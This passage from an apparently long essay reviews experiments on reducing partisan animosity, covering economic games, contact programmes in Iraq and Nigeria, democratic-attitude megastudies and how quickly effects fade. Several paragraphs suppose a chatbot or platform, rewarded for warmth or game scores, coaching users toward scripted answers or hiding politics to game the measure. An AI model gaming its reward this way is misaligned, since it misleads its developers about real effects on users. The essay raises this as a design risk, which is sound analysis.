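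Ordinary partisans can also combine accuracy with dislike. The Democrats and Republicans in the 2019 experiment imitated each other convincingly when hostility between the parties was high. In Brand and colleagues' experiment, some participants added insults to the arguments they wrote for their opponents. One wrote that people who refuse vaccines are "idiots" who expect to become magnetic. The researchers removed such insults before anyone rated the arguments, so that raters couldn't use them to identify the writer. This made the test a fairer measure of knowledge, but it also meant that contempt didn't lower the score.

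People who passed that test did judge their opponents less harshly, but usually only slightly. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, the difference depended on the rule for passing. Under the absolute rule, which non-vegans passed far more often than vegans, 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative rule, which both sides passed equally often, the figures were 58% and 56%. Most of the larger difference may therefore reflect which side people were on. Even the small differences don't show that understanding reduces contempt, since people with less contempt may try harder to represent the other side well.

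Gamba and colleagues turned the test into a game to see whether playing it would change players' feelings. They had 203 students argue for their own side or the opposite side of issues such as abortion, either in writing or in an anonymous online debate. Other participants judged who had the best argument and who was pretending, and players earned more if they were convincing. Players who argued the opposite side later felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them. But players the judges considered authentic didn't warm any more than the others. That comparison was imprecise and included students who had argued their own side, so it can't rule out a modest link between performance and warmth.

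Gamba and colleagues suggest that preparing and reflecting changed people's feelings, and that how well they performed did not. If so, a system rewarded for high scores could remove the useful part of the exercise. For example, a student who spends 25 minutes working out why a decent person might oppose abortion may come to think better of people who do. Submitting a chatbot's essay instead would probably earn the student a higher score without that benefit.

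Understanding opponents accurately doesn't by itself count as depolarization, because it needn't change how people regard or treat them. A campaign strategist may study the other side's voters closely to frighten them into staying at home. Someone who learns what her opponents want may also like them less, and with good reason. But accuracy is still valuable when people want to handle a conflict better. Two neighbours who can each state the other's case are at least arguing about views that one of them holds, and neither can be talked into goodwill based on a false picture of the other.

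## Do people who report warmer feelings treat opponents better?

A Democrat who has come to like Republicans, or to understand their reasons, may still turn one down for a job. Behavioural measures record how people treat opponents when they have something to give or withhold. Better treatment is worth having even if feelings stay the same. It also helps check warmth ratings, since someone who likes Republicans more should presumably stop treating them unfairly. In three experiments that measured both, however, feelings and conduct often did not change together.

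### What good treatment costs

In the dictator game, one player receives some money, decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say, and keeps the rest. Iyengar and Westwood had Americans play it in 2012 with $10 a round and a short description of the second player that included their party. Both sides gave opponents an average of 68 cents less than they gave members of their own party. Democrats gave $3.82 to Democrats and $3.14 to Republicans, while Republicans gave $3.36 to Republicans and $2.68 to Democrats.

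The trust game adds a second step. The researchers triple whatever the first player sends, and the second player can return any amount of it. The first player may send little because he dislikes his partner or just because he fears getting nothing back. In a follow-up, Iyengar and Westwood included a partner whose party they didn't reveal. Compared with what they sent this partner, people sent opponents 63 cents less and members of their own party 30 cents more. In *Tribalism in America* (2021), Whitt and colleagues repeated both kinds of game with a national sample in May 2019 and again found that partisans gave more to their own side and trusted it more.

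In other measures, people choose between two profiles, such as two job applicants. Iyengar and Westwood described two students competing for a scholarship, one of them president of the Young Democrats and the other of the Young Republicans. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the student from their own party. Even when the Republican had better grades, Democrats picked him only about 30% of the time, though they had nothing to lose by picking him.

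Researchers also measure willingness to meet opponents, but people can agree to a dinner without giving up the evening it would take to attend. Researchers can also observe what people do outside a survey. *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict* (2023) describes an experiment with Nigerian farmers and herders who were fighting over land, in which the researchers observed how people behaved in markets and at social events. People who treat the other group well in those settings face the usual consequences of dealing with that group, which may include their neighbours' disapproval.

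When people can treat an opponent well without giving anything up, we learn little about those who do but a lot about those who refuse, because self-interest can't explain the refusal.

### Harming an opponent for nothing

Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, built a game around such a refusal. They ran three studies with 1,842 Democrats and Republicans in the months before the 2024 presidential election. In the first study, 346 people played a trust game. Person A has $2.50 and can keep it or send it to Person B, who then decides whether to share a larger sum or take it all. In the second study, 494 people played the "nastiness game". It starts the same way, but B gets $2.50 regardless and chooses only whether A gets anything.

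| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Either game: A keeps the money | $2.50 | $0 |
| Trust game: A sends it and B shares | $3.75 | $3.75 |
| Trust game: A sends it and B takes everything | $0 | $11 |
| Nastiness game: A sends it and B lets A have a share | $3.75 | $2.50 |
| Nastiness game: A sends it and B leaves A with nothing | $0 | $2.50 |

In the trust game, 33.5% of people took everything from a member of their own party and 53.5% took everything from an opponent. Sharing cost them $7.25, so greed may explain part of this. But greed can't explain the results of the nastiness game, in which 8.1% left a member of their own party with nothing and 34.0% left an opponent with nothing. People treated a partner of unknown party about as well as one from their own, so the difference came from treating opponents worse.

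Many of those who harmed an opponent thought they were doing the right thing. Fetchenhauer and colleagues asked them how they should decide, on a scale from 1 (send nothing) to 7 (send the money), and 45.8% answered 1, the most common response. A video that makes Republicans seem likeable may not change this belief, because a person can like someone and still think that Republican voters deserve no favours.

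The third study tested whether such a video changes behavior. About half of its 1,002 participants watched a video of strangers with opposing views building a bar together and then talking over a beer. This video had reduced partisan animosity the most in the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues. The other participants watched no video. Everyone then played the nastiness game with a member of each party.

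The video raised liking for opponents by 0.14 SD and feelings of closeness to them by 0.20 SD. It didn't significantly raise trust, measured by whether people sent money to an opponent (58.6% of viewers did, compared with 54.9% of the control group). But fewer viewers harmed an opponent by leaving them with nothing (21.9%, compared with 28.5% of the control group; p = 0.017). Fetchenhauer and colleagues found no significant fall in discriminatory harm, where people harmed an opponent but spared a member of their own party (p = 0.075).

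In the abstract, they write that the video "did not reduce discriminatory reciprocity". That claim is stronger than their figures support. Harm to opponents fell by almost a quarter, or about 0.15 SD, roughly as much as liking rose. The odds of discriminatory harm were an estimated 24% lower among viewers, but the plausible range ran from 44% lower to 3% higher, so the study was too small to distinguish a useful effect from no effect.

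There is also reason to be cautious about the fall in harm, because the researchers told viewers that their partners had watched the same video. Viewers may have been kinder because they thought the video had softened their partners too, or because they had something in common with them. A Republican they meet at work probably won't have seen it. Because the results compare groups, they also don't show whether the people who warmed to their opponents were the ones who stopped harming them.

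### Mixed football teams in Iraq

Two field experiments in places with recent religious violence changed how people behaved but not most of their attitudes. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa 2020) studied amateur football teams of Christians who had fled the Islamic State (ISIS). Teams were randomly assigned to receive either three Muslim or three Christian extra players for a two-month league.

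In a football league, Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week.

Mousa found no detectable change in behaviour away from football. Players with Muslim teammates were no more likely to attend a mixed dinner, or to use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car. They were also no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslims just as much for what Christians had suffered. But their agreement with statements about national unity, such as that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary, rose by 0.43 SD.

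A system rewarded for making Christians comfortable with Muslim neighbours would therefore have received no credit for the mixed teams. It would have received a lot of credit if it were rewarded for agreement about national unity, even though that agreement didn't lead anyone to visit the restaurant.

The behaviours that improved were also mostly those that required little of players. A player gave up nothing by voting for a Muslim, and could sign up for a mixed team by answering a survey question. Weekly training takes effort, but players who already had Muslim teammates could train with Muslims by staying with the same group. Mousa argues that staying together wasn't the whole explanation, because 15% of the mixed teams recruited Muslim players from other teams or from the neighbourhood. Driving to Mosul, by contrast, took time, fuel and some courage.

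The trip to Mosul also differed from the prize vote in that it involved strangers instead of fellow players, so the experiment can't show whether the cost or the strangers kept people away. With only 183 to 459 Christian players, depending on the outcome, it could also have missed a small increase in visits.

### Mixed computer classes in Nigeria

Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination*, recruited 849 young Christian and Muslim men from poor neighbourhoods of Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of deadly riots between the two groups. They invited 549 of them to a free 16-week computer course and kept the other 300 as a control group. They assigned about two-thirds of the students to religiously mixed classes and the rest to classes of their own religion. The course contained no messages about peace, and the researchers described the project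 as a study of vocational training, so the men had little reason to present themselves as peacemakers in their answers.

A month or more after the course, the men rated how well words such as "fanatical", "honest" and "peaceful" described the other religion. Mixed classes made no difference to any of the three prejudice scores, and the study was large enough to detect an effect as big as those typically found in earlier research on contact.

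The men also played a dictator game with 100 naira, worth about 50 US cents. They saw only the other man's first name, which in Kaduna reveals his religion, and whether he was a classmate. The table shows average gifts in naira. Because of rounding, the last column may not exactly match the other two.

| | To own religion | To other religion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 25.7 | 23.8 | 1.9 |
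| Same-religion class | 31.6 | 26.2 | 5.4 |
| Mixed class | 29.9 | 28.3 | 1.7 |

Men from mixed classes discriminated much less than men from same-religion classes, but about as much as men who had taken no course. The classes differed mainly because students in same-religion classes had become more generous to their own group. Scacco and Warren suggest that these students had bonded with one another, and that mixed classes help partly by leaving less time for such bonding. Without the control group, the experiment would have seemed to show that contact with the other religion reduces discrimination below its usual level.

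Some of the gifts went to classmates. When the researchers counted only gifts to strangers, mixed classes still seemed to reduce discrimination compared with same-religion classes, but the effect was smaller. It remained significant among Christians but not in the full sample.

A second game measured harm. A player could destroy another man's 50-naira notes and earn 10 naira for each one. Players destroyed at least one note in 66% of rounds, but they treated men of the two religions almost equally. Mixed classes seemed to remove the little discrimination there was, though the evidence for this was weak.

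### Less discrimination or better treatment?

The table also shows that whether a programme looks successful can depend on the score used. Men from mixed classes gave people of the other religion 4.5 naira more than men who took no course did. They also gave more to their own religion, so the gap between the two gifts barely changed. A system rewarded for reducing discrimination, measured as that gap, would get almost no credit for the mixed classes. It would be penalized for the same-religion classes, even though men from those classes also gave slightly more to the other religion.

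A discrimination score can also improve because people become meaner to their own side, a weakness it shares with the thermometer gap. In the nastiness game, a person who used to harm only opponents would stop counting as discriminatory if he started harming everyone.

Whether to score how people treat opponents, or the difference between how they treat opponents and their own side, depends on the situation. Only one applicant can get a job, so an employer who becomes kinder to everybody but always prefers his own party hasn't helped the opponents who apply. But a stranger who needs help changing a tyre benefits when people stop, even if they would stop more readily for their own side. A team should record how people treat each side separately, so it can see where a change in the difference came from.

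### Are games too artificial?

Few people ever divide $10 with a stranger when all they know about him is his party, and Fetchenhauer and colleagues acknowledge the objection that games are abstract and artificial. They reply that their participants made decisions about real money. They paid only one participant in ten, for one decision each, but cite research in which paying everyone or raising the stakes made little difference to behaviour. This answers the concern that people don't take games seriously, but it doesn't show that they act the same way elsewhere.

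Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested whether choices in laboratory games predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Participants in London played dictator, trust and other games. On another day, as they left the building, each met a research assistant who asked for help with two bulky boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a charity or the laboratory. Of the 48 correlations between choices in the games and behaviour outside, only one was significant, when about two would be expected by chance.

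That result is less damning than it sounds, because the samples were small. Between 44 and 73 people faced each situation, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the tests would have missed many weaker relationships. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.14 across earlier studies, which is weak but not zero.

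They also ran their own experiments, in which they gradually made the dictator game more like a request for a charitable donation. The recipient became someone in real need, and participants earned the money before they divided it and gave it face to face. As the game became more realistic, it got much better at predicting whether the same people would donate to a charity collector in a university square, but no better at predicting whether they would click on a link about volunteering a few weeks later.

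A game can therefore be a reasonable proxy for conduct if it closely resembles that conduct. Researchers who care about political discrimination in hiring should have managers choose between applicants for an actual job rather than divide $10. Even a realistic hiring task may reveal little about how those managers treat a neighbour with opposing politics.

These studies concern generosity in general, not the treatment of opponents. How much a person gives in a dictator game may poorly predict whether he lends strangers his phone, but the difference between what he gives Democrats and Republicans may better predict how he treats them at work. Researchers would need to test that separately.

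### Rewarding good conduct

Games are the easiest behavioural measure for a system to collect, and also the easiest to coach users on. A chatbot rewarded for results in the nastiness game could tell users that decent people always let Person A have the money. Users could follow this advice at no cost and still refuse to hire Republicans. Changing the rules and payoffs between training and testing would help prevent this.

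Real money is a limited safeguard here because the average stakes were small. Each participant in the trust game made six decisions, and only one participant in ten was paid for one of them. Sharing meant taking $3.75 instead of $11, but if every decision was equally likely to count, it cost a participant at most about 12 cents on average. A user might well give that up to please a friendly chatbot.

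Rewarding trust carries a further risk, because trust can be misplaced. In the trust game, only 46.5% of people shared with an opponent, so sending an opponent $2.50 returned an average of $1.74. A system rewarded for getting users to trust their opponents would have led them to lose money on average. Rewarding fair treatment is safer because it doesn't require users to misjudge anyone. If enough people on both sides became fairer, trusting opponents would also become profitable.

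Platforms already log a great deal of real conduct between opponents, such as replies, insults and blocked accounts, but they also control the conditions that produce it. A platform could raise the share of polite replies by offering a courteous sentence that users can post with one click, much as GPT-3 did in the gun-law chats. It could also cut the number of insults by never showing Democrats a post by a Republican. Both changes might make the site more pleasant, but neither requires users to treat anyone better once the change is undone.

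Choices that require people to give up time or money outside the system are harder to fake than stated intentions. A chatbot can easily get a Democrat to say he would have dinner with Republicans, but he has to attend the dinner himself. What people give up to attend has to stay the same, though. If a platform pays for the meal and books a famous chef, more people will come for the food.

Such choices are also rare, so changes in them are hard to detect. Suppose 5% of people would normally accept an invitation to a dinner with the other party and turn up, and a programme raises this to 6%. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, compared with about 400 in each group for a 0.2 SD rise in warmth. If a system learns by comparing thousands of messages, sending 16,000 dinner invitations for each comparison is impractical, so its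 developers will be tempted to train it on a quicker measure. Measuring these choices is more practical as a check on the few versions that they seriously consider releasing.

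## Do warmer feelings bring more support for democratic rules?

Treating opponents fairly includes giving them a fair chance to win elections. A Democrat can be generous to a Republican stranger and still want Democratic officials to close polling stations in Republican areas. Scholars often assume that reducing partisan animosity also makes people more committed to democratic rules. People who see the other party as a menace have a motive to keep it out of power by any means, and they may set aside principles they otherwise hold to do so.

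If warmer feelings bring more support for democratic rules, a system could optimize for warmth as a surrogate endpoint for democratic attitudes. Comparisons between people give some reason to doubt this. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of antidemocratic attitudes in the United States, divided people into thirds by affective polarization. The most polarized third gave the most support to partisan censorship, but the least polarized third gave the most support to political violence and to reducing the number of polling stations in the other party's areas. All of these differences were tiny.

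### Making people friendlier and watching their politics

To test whether warmth changes political attitudes, researchers have to raise it in randomly chosen people. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) did this in five experiments, reported in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* In four of them, participants played three rounds of a trust game as the player who receives money. They believed that a member of the other party was deciding how much to send, based largely on the participant's party. But the researchers had fixed the amounts, so some participants received a generous sum every round and others received nothing.

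People who met the generous partner felt much warmer toward the other party and more comfortable mixing with its members. But they were no less willing to accept violations of democratic norms, even in concrete cases where breaking a norm would help their own side. In two of the experiments, participants also saw how their own member of Congress had voted on three issues. People who had just warmed to the other party were no harder on a representative who voted against their views, though they should have been if animosity makes voters forgive their own politicians.

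The fifth experiment, which replaced the game with two corrections of false beliefs and an exercise about a friend in the other party, also left support for democratic norms unchanged. Broockman and colleagues estimate that they had undone the equivalent of three decades of growth in affective polarization. They argue that feelings matter most when people have little other information. Someone asked about an imaginary Republican neighbour can rely only on his feelings about Republicans, but when he judges a politician he can also consider her votes and the state of the economy.

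*Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Voelkel, Chu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from three studies with 8,385 people. Some participants wrote about a member of the other party whom they liked and respected. Others learned what its supporters really thought about policy, or watched a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and John McCain, while a control group watched one about neckties. The treatments reduced dislike by about 2 to 4 points out of 100. None significantly reduced support for an undemocratic candidate, for redrawing districts to suppress the other party's votes, or for violence.

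Those changes in feeling were small, so any effect on democratic attitudes would have been smaller. Suppose a treatment warms people by 3 points, or about 0.15 SD, and a quarter of that effect carries over to democratic attitudes. Researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the result, and the largest of the three studies had 4,023 in total. The studies are therefore good evidence against a large spillover, but they could easily have missed a small one.

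Both teams also measured attitudes soon after the treatment, so they could have missed any slower effect of warmth on politics. *Third Time's the Charm?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a test of three treatments that each last several weeks.

### Twenty-five treatments and eight outcomes

The 2024 megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues is a better test because some of its treatments reduced animosity much more. It measured eight outcomes, each scored from 0 to 100. The animosity score averaged a feeling thermometer and a dictator game in which people divided 50 cents with a supporter of the other party. The control group gave 17.6 cents, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents on average. Treatments that raised thermometer ratings most also tended to raise gifts most (a correlation of 0.83), so warmer ratings came with some generosity, at least when it cost only a few cents.

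Twenty-three treatments reduced animosity, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. These counts exaggerate the contrast because fewer treatments targeted the last two outcomes. An earlier draft, *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022), reports that 24 of the 25 treatments targeted animosity, 16 targeted violence and 12 targeted undemocratic practices.

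A fairer test is whether the treatments that most increased warmth also most improved democratic attitudes. The researchers estimated the effect of each of 25 treatments on eight outcomes. A plot of any two outcomes, such as animosity and social distance, would have one dot per treatment, showing its effect on both. If the dots lie close to a rising line, the correlation is near 1, and treatments that improve one outcome also tend to improve the other. The table shows how effects on the other outcomes correlate with effects on animosity.

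| Outcome | Control group's average (0–100) | Correlation with effects on animosity |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of people in general | 53.5 | 0.73 |
| Social distance from opponents | 30.7 | 0.71 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | 20.9 | 0.60 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 52.5 | 0.56 |
| Biased evaluation of political facts | 51.6 | 0.45 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 0.25 |
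| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | −0.02 |

A treatment's effect on warmth predicts its effect on social outcomes such as distance and distrust fairly well. It poorly predicts whether the treatment reduces support for breaking democratic rules, and does not predict whether it reduces support for violence. Academics and practitioners who work on polarization expected stronger relationships. When the researchers asked them to forecast the effects, their forecasts implied correlations of about 0.5 between animosity and both kinds of support.

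The correlations are uncertain because they are estimated from only 25 treatments. The plausible range is about −0.2 to 0.6 for undemocratic practices and about 0.2 to 0.8 for undemocratic candidates, so the two correlations may not differ. Random error also pulls correlations toward zero when effects are small, as most effects on violence were.

The individual treatments are easier to interpret. The next table shows where six of the 25 ranked on each outcome, with 1st being the largest improvement.

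| Treatment | Animosity | Undemocratic practices | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of political opponents bonding | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| Message about an "exhausted majority" | 2nd | 22nd (raised support) | 22nd |
| Video correcting exaggerated ideas about division | 5th | 3rd | 1st |
| Correction about opponents' commitment to democracy | 7th | 1st | 3rd |
| Video about democratic collapse | 13th | 2nd | 25th (raised support) |
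| Joint advert by rival candidates for governor | 21st | 4th | 2nd |

The bonding video lowered animosity by 10.5 points and the "exhausted majority" message by 10.2, a difference that chance could easily produce. A system that optimized for warmth would have been almost equally likely to pick either one. But the message, which blamed the news media for polarization and told people that most Americans were tired of it, increased support for undemocratic practices. Two other treatments that reduced animosity did the same, including writing about a likable opponent. The researchers found that the increase came from different political groups in different treatments, so there was probably no single cause.

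Such a search would not have selected the joint advert, in which the 2020 Democratic and Republican candidates for governor of Utah promised to respect the result of their election. The advert lowered animosity by only about 2 points, but it was among the best treatments for reducing support for both undemocratic practices and violence.

One treatment also casts doubt on the idea that people support breaking the rules mainly because they feel threatened. Participants read that their own party dominated American politics and would continue to do so. This should have made the other party less frightening, but it didn't reduce animosity, and it increased support for undemocratic practices. The treatment that most reduced support for such practices showed people how few of their opponents supported them. Perhaps people are less willing to break the rules when they don't expect the other side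 to.

Optimizing for one democratic attitude instead of warmth wouldn't solve the problem. The video about democratic collapse showed unrest and police repression abroad, followed by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It lowered support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for violence by 2.3 points. The increase came from the most conservative Republicans, many of whom may have seen the Capitol riot as a legitimate protest. The video about division was safer. The University of Illinois Chicago reported that it was one of only three treatments that improved all three main outcomes.

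### Opposing a practice but voting for the candidate

The two measures of undemocratic attitudes differ in what people would have to give up to uphold democratic rules. The practices measure covered, for example, whether people thought their own party should refuse to accept elections it loses. The candidates measure covered how they would vote if their own party's candidate took that position. The control group averaged 26.5 on the practices measure and 52.5 on the candidates measure, so many people evidently oppose breaking the rules but would still vote for someone who does it.

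A chatbot optimized for depolarization could exploit this gap by teaching users to say that parties should accept defeat, which nearly everyone recognizes as the right answer, without reducing votes for undemocratic candidates. The candidates measure is harder to improve this way because people have to imagine helping the other party win.

Animosity was more closely linked to support for undemocratic candidates than to support for undemocratic practices. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to abandon their own candidate when they feel less dislike for the party that would benefit. But only the four treatments that reduced animosity most also significantly reduced support for undemocratic candidates, which may be why the weaker treatments in earlier studies had no effect.

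Part of this link might reflect weaker party loyalty. A Democrat who has warmed to Republicans may be more willing to vote for one even when the Democratic candidate has done nothing wrong. Researchers could test this by asking some participants about candidates who obey the rules. Either way, increasing warmth wasn't the most effective way to reduce support for undemocratic candidates. The two treatments that reduced it most had larger effects than their effects on animosity would predict.

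### Scores that have little room to fall

A treatment can't lower the score of someone who already answers 0. The control group averaged only 10.8 on support for violence. If 70% of people answered 0, the other 30% would have averaged 36, and a treatment would have to lower their answers by 10 points to reduce the overall average by 3. Reiljan, Cicchi and Patkós call this the "floor effect" in *Polarization Versus Democracy*. They planned more nuanced questions for a chatbot experiment in Hungary, so that fewer people would start at the bottom of the scale.

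The floor effect doesn't explain the pattern in the megastudy, though it may well hide some benefits of warmth. Scores for violence and undemocratic practices had room to fall. The best treatment for violence cut the average by about a quarter, and the best for undemocratic practices cut it by about a fifth, while the bonding video cut average animosity by only 15%. Most of the treatments that lowered the violence and undemocratic-practice scores furthest were not among those that made people warmest.

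### Nine democracies

All of these experiments took place in the United States, which may be an unusual case. In 2026, the University of Bergen described an experiment by the political scientist Lars Erik Berntzen and his colleagues on about 18,000 people in the United States, Brazil and seven European democracies. Each person named the party whose supporters they liked most and the one whose supporters they liked least. A third of them then read that research had found a lot in common between the two groups, and wrote down at least three similarities. Another third read the opposite and wrote down differences. The rest did neither.

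Writing about similarities raised ratings of the least-liked group by almost 4 points on average. The increase was about 10 points in the UK, 7 in Poland and 3 to 5 in Germany, Sweden and Italy. In the United States it was about 3 points and narrowly missed statistical significance, and in France, Spain and Brazil ratings barely changed. Writing about differences didn't make people more hostile, and in several countries it made them slightly warmer, perhaps because thinking about opponents in any detail makes them seem more human.

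Across all nine countries combined, people who wrote about similarities were less inclined to avoid opponents and less likely to approve of discrimination against them. They also gave more support to universal suffrage and to the disliked party's right to contest elections. They were no less tolerant of politicians who break the rules, and their support for aggression, which was already low, didn't change. Berntzen said willingness to compromise also grew, but the pooled increase wasn't significant after correcting for the seven outcomes tested.

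The pooled figures average over large differences between countries. In the UK, Poland, Germany and Sweden, the writing task improved at least one attitude toward opponents as people and at least one toward the political system. In the United States, it improved neither kind of attitude. In Italy, people warmed to their opponents, but several outcomes got worse, including support for aggression, which rose, and support for democratic norms, which fell.

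Nearly all the megastudy's treatments reduced American hostility, which is evidence against Berntzen's suggestion that it may have become too strong for an experiment to reduce. Americans' views of democratic rules can also change, since a correction reduced support for undemocratic practices by 5.8 points. A more likely explanation is that, in the United States, those views depend more on what people expect from the other party than on how much they like it.

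Even where the writing task improved democratic attitudes, warmer feelings may not have been the reason. In Brazil, support for undemocratic norms fell slightly even though ratings of opponents didn't rise. A woman who has just listed three things she shares with a rival party's supporters has been thinking of them as fellow citizens, so she may be more willing to defend their right to vote even if she doesn't like them any better.

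The researchers tried to separate these routes with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. More of the effect seemed to pass through feelings toward a party's supporters than through feelings toward its politicians. But the researchers had randomized the writing task, not the feelings. If the task made people both warmer and more aware of what they shared, they could have mistaken an effect of that awareness for an effect of warmth.

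This uncertainty matters under optimization because a system rewarded for warmth would replace the writing task with anything that raised warmth ratings more, such as a funny video about the other party's supporters. The change could remove the part of the task that made people more willing to respect their opponents' rights.

### When dislike has a good reason

These studies count a fall in animosity as an improvement, but some animosity comes from real disputes. *Beyond Observational Relationships* (Gidron, Adams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 11,001 people in ten Western countries. It asked some to describe the parties' disagreements on economic issues such as taxes, and others to describe those on cultural issues such as national identity. A control group wrote about where they would like to go on holiday. Describing either kind of disagreement lowered people's trust in their opponents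 by 0.04 to 0.06 SD.

Among people who answered the cultural question, trust fell mainly among right-wing respondents who brought up immigration. This finding is less certain because respondents chose whether to mention immigration. The main effect was also small, although a few minutes of writing can't show the effect of years of political argument.

For the trust question, respondents rated how often they could rely on opponents to do what is right for the country. Someone who thinks the other side's immigration policy will harm the country has a reason to answer "rarely", whatever he thinks of its supporters as neighbours. A platform could raise his trust rating by showing him posts about beaches instead of politics, but the dispute would remain and he would know less about it.

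Dislike can also be a response to how a party behaves. *Choosing Democracy Over Party?* (Eroglu, Finkel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with over 41,000 people in 33 countries. Participants watched a three-minute video about either space exploration or the benefits of democracy. They then chose between two imaginary candidates, one from their preferred party who violated a democratic norm, such as media freedom, and one from a less-liked party who upheld it. They gave their choice on a scale from 0 (certain to vote for their own party's candidate) to 10 (certain to vote for the other).

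Among people who had watched the space video, the most polarized scored 1.8 points lower than the least polarized, meaning they were more loyal to the candidate who broke the rules. The videos about democracy weakened this relationship by 22%. They also slightly increased polarization, measured as the spread of a person's ratings across parties, because people warmed to parties that respect democratic rules while their ratings of undemocratic parties stayed the same. Both effects occurred mainly in highly polarized countries and in autocracies or flawed democracies. Software trained to narrow the spread would have rejected these videos, even though they made people more willing to vote for democracy over their own party.

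The nine-country experiment shows the opposite risk, because its writing task warmed people toward supporters of populist radical-right parties about as much as toward supporters of other parties. Some of those supporters may be decent people whom voters have misjudged. But a voter who fears that such a party would take away her rights needs to know whether her fear is justified, and she can't learn that from a list of things she has in common with its supporters.

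Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, makes a related objection to bridging, which is selecting content because it appeals across a divide. Some people can only state their case in terms their opponents will resent, and he worries that a system that pushes bridging too far will soften or silence dissent. He asks whether climate campaigners should have to tone down alarming news.

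This objection doesn't justify all partisan hostility. A voter can work to defeat a party that threatens elections without wanting its supporters to lose their jobs. A team could therefore reward a system for improving users' feelings toward ordinary supporters, while checking that users still oppose leaders who break the rules as strongly as before. A treatment that made users more tolerant of such leaders would fail the check, even if it also made them feel much warmer toward the supporters.

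### Would calmer people stop voting?

People who dislike their opponents less may also care less who wins. In the nine-country survey, people who felt colder toward the other side were somewhat more likely to say they would vote. If hostility were the reason, a successful depolarization programme might lower turnout.

In the experiment, writing about similarities made people feel warmer on average but didn't reduce their intention to vote. People who follow politics closely may be both more hostile and more likely to vote, in which case reducing their hostility wouldn't necessarily make them less likely to vote.

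This is reassuring about a short writing task, but less so about a feed that people use every day. The task asked people to think about politics, whereas a feed can reduce hostility by hiding politics, and users who never hear about an election may not vote in it. It is also easier for people to keep saying in surveys that they intend to vote than to keep voting, so researchers testing such a feed would need to measure actual turnout.

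## How long do the effects last?

Researchers usually ask people how they feel about the other party a few minutes after showing them a video or having them talk to one of its supporters. If a Democrat feels warmer toward Republicans that day but as cold as before a week later, the treatment has done little to change how he treats Republicans he meets after that.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment reduced partisan animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, three-quarters of that reduction had disappeared after one week. That leaves about 1.4 points, and if the rest faded at the same rate, about 0.3 points would remain after two weeks and almost nothing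 after a month.

Holliday and his co-authors also ran two experiments to test whether more treatment would help. In one, with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments in one sitting. In the other, with over 5,000, they repeated treatments over time as "booster shots". Neither made the reductions substantially larger or longer-lasting.

Two average treatments would lower animosity by almost 11 points if their effects added up, but the effects may overlap. Someone who has just thought about a likable Republican may gain little from a video about another one. Fast fading also limits what repetition can achieve. If a weekly booster always added the full 5.4 points and three-quarters of the total faded before the next one, the gain would never exceed 7.2 points just after a booster or 1.8 points just before the next.

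Holliday and colleagues conclude that lasting depolarization will probably require changes in how political elites behave and in the incentives that reward conflict. They may be right, but their experiments show only that the effects of brief treatments fade, not that changing those incentives would work better. They also consider dialogue the most effective existing treatment, although hard to provide on a large scale. For example, in *Couples Therapy for a Divided America*, Baron, Blair and colleagues report that workshops modelled on marriage counselling reduced polarization in a randomized trial at four American universities.

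### Conversations between strangers

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, tested a much shorter form of dialogue. In their first study, 478 people spent about 12 minutes on a video call with a supporter of the other party, describing their perfect day. The researchers told only some of them which party their partner supported. Those who were told rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer than the rest did, a difference of 0.34 SD. They were also more likely to think the other party respected theirs. Three months later, neither effect remained, and the difference in warmth was −0.02 SD.

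Both groups were asked to have the same conversation, so the gain came from knowing that a pleasant stranger supported the other party. People may have pictured that stranger when they rated the other party's voters a few minutes later, and someone else when they rated them again after three months.

In a second study with 338 people, talking about a perfect day again made people warmer, by 0.41 SD. Talking about why they preferred their own party, or what they disliked about the other one, had no significant effect on warmth. But people who discussed the other party's flaws became more convinced that dialogue between the parties was important. A system rewarded for immediate warmth would steer users toward talking about perfect days instead of politics, even if the political conversations had a more lasting benefit.

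A British experiment gives some reason to think the effects might last. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* (de Jong, 2024), 582 Labour and Conservative voters had anonymous ten-minute text chats about immigration or redistribution. Each could see the other's party and opinion throughout. The table shows the effects on three 11-point scales.

| Outcome | Straight after | Two to three weeks later |
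|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for the other party's voters | +1.19 | +0.19 (not significant) |
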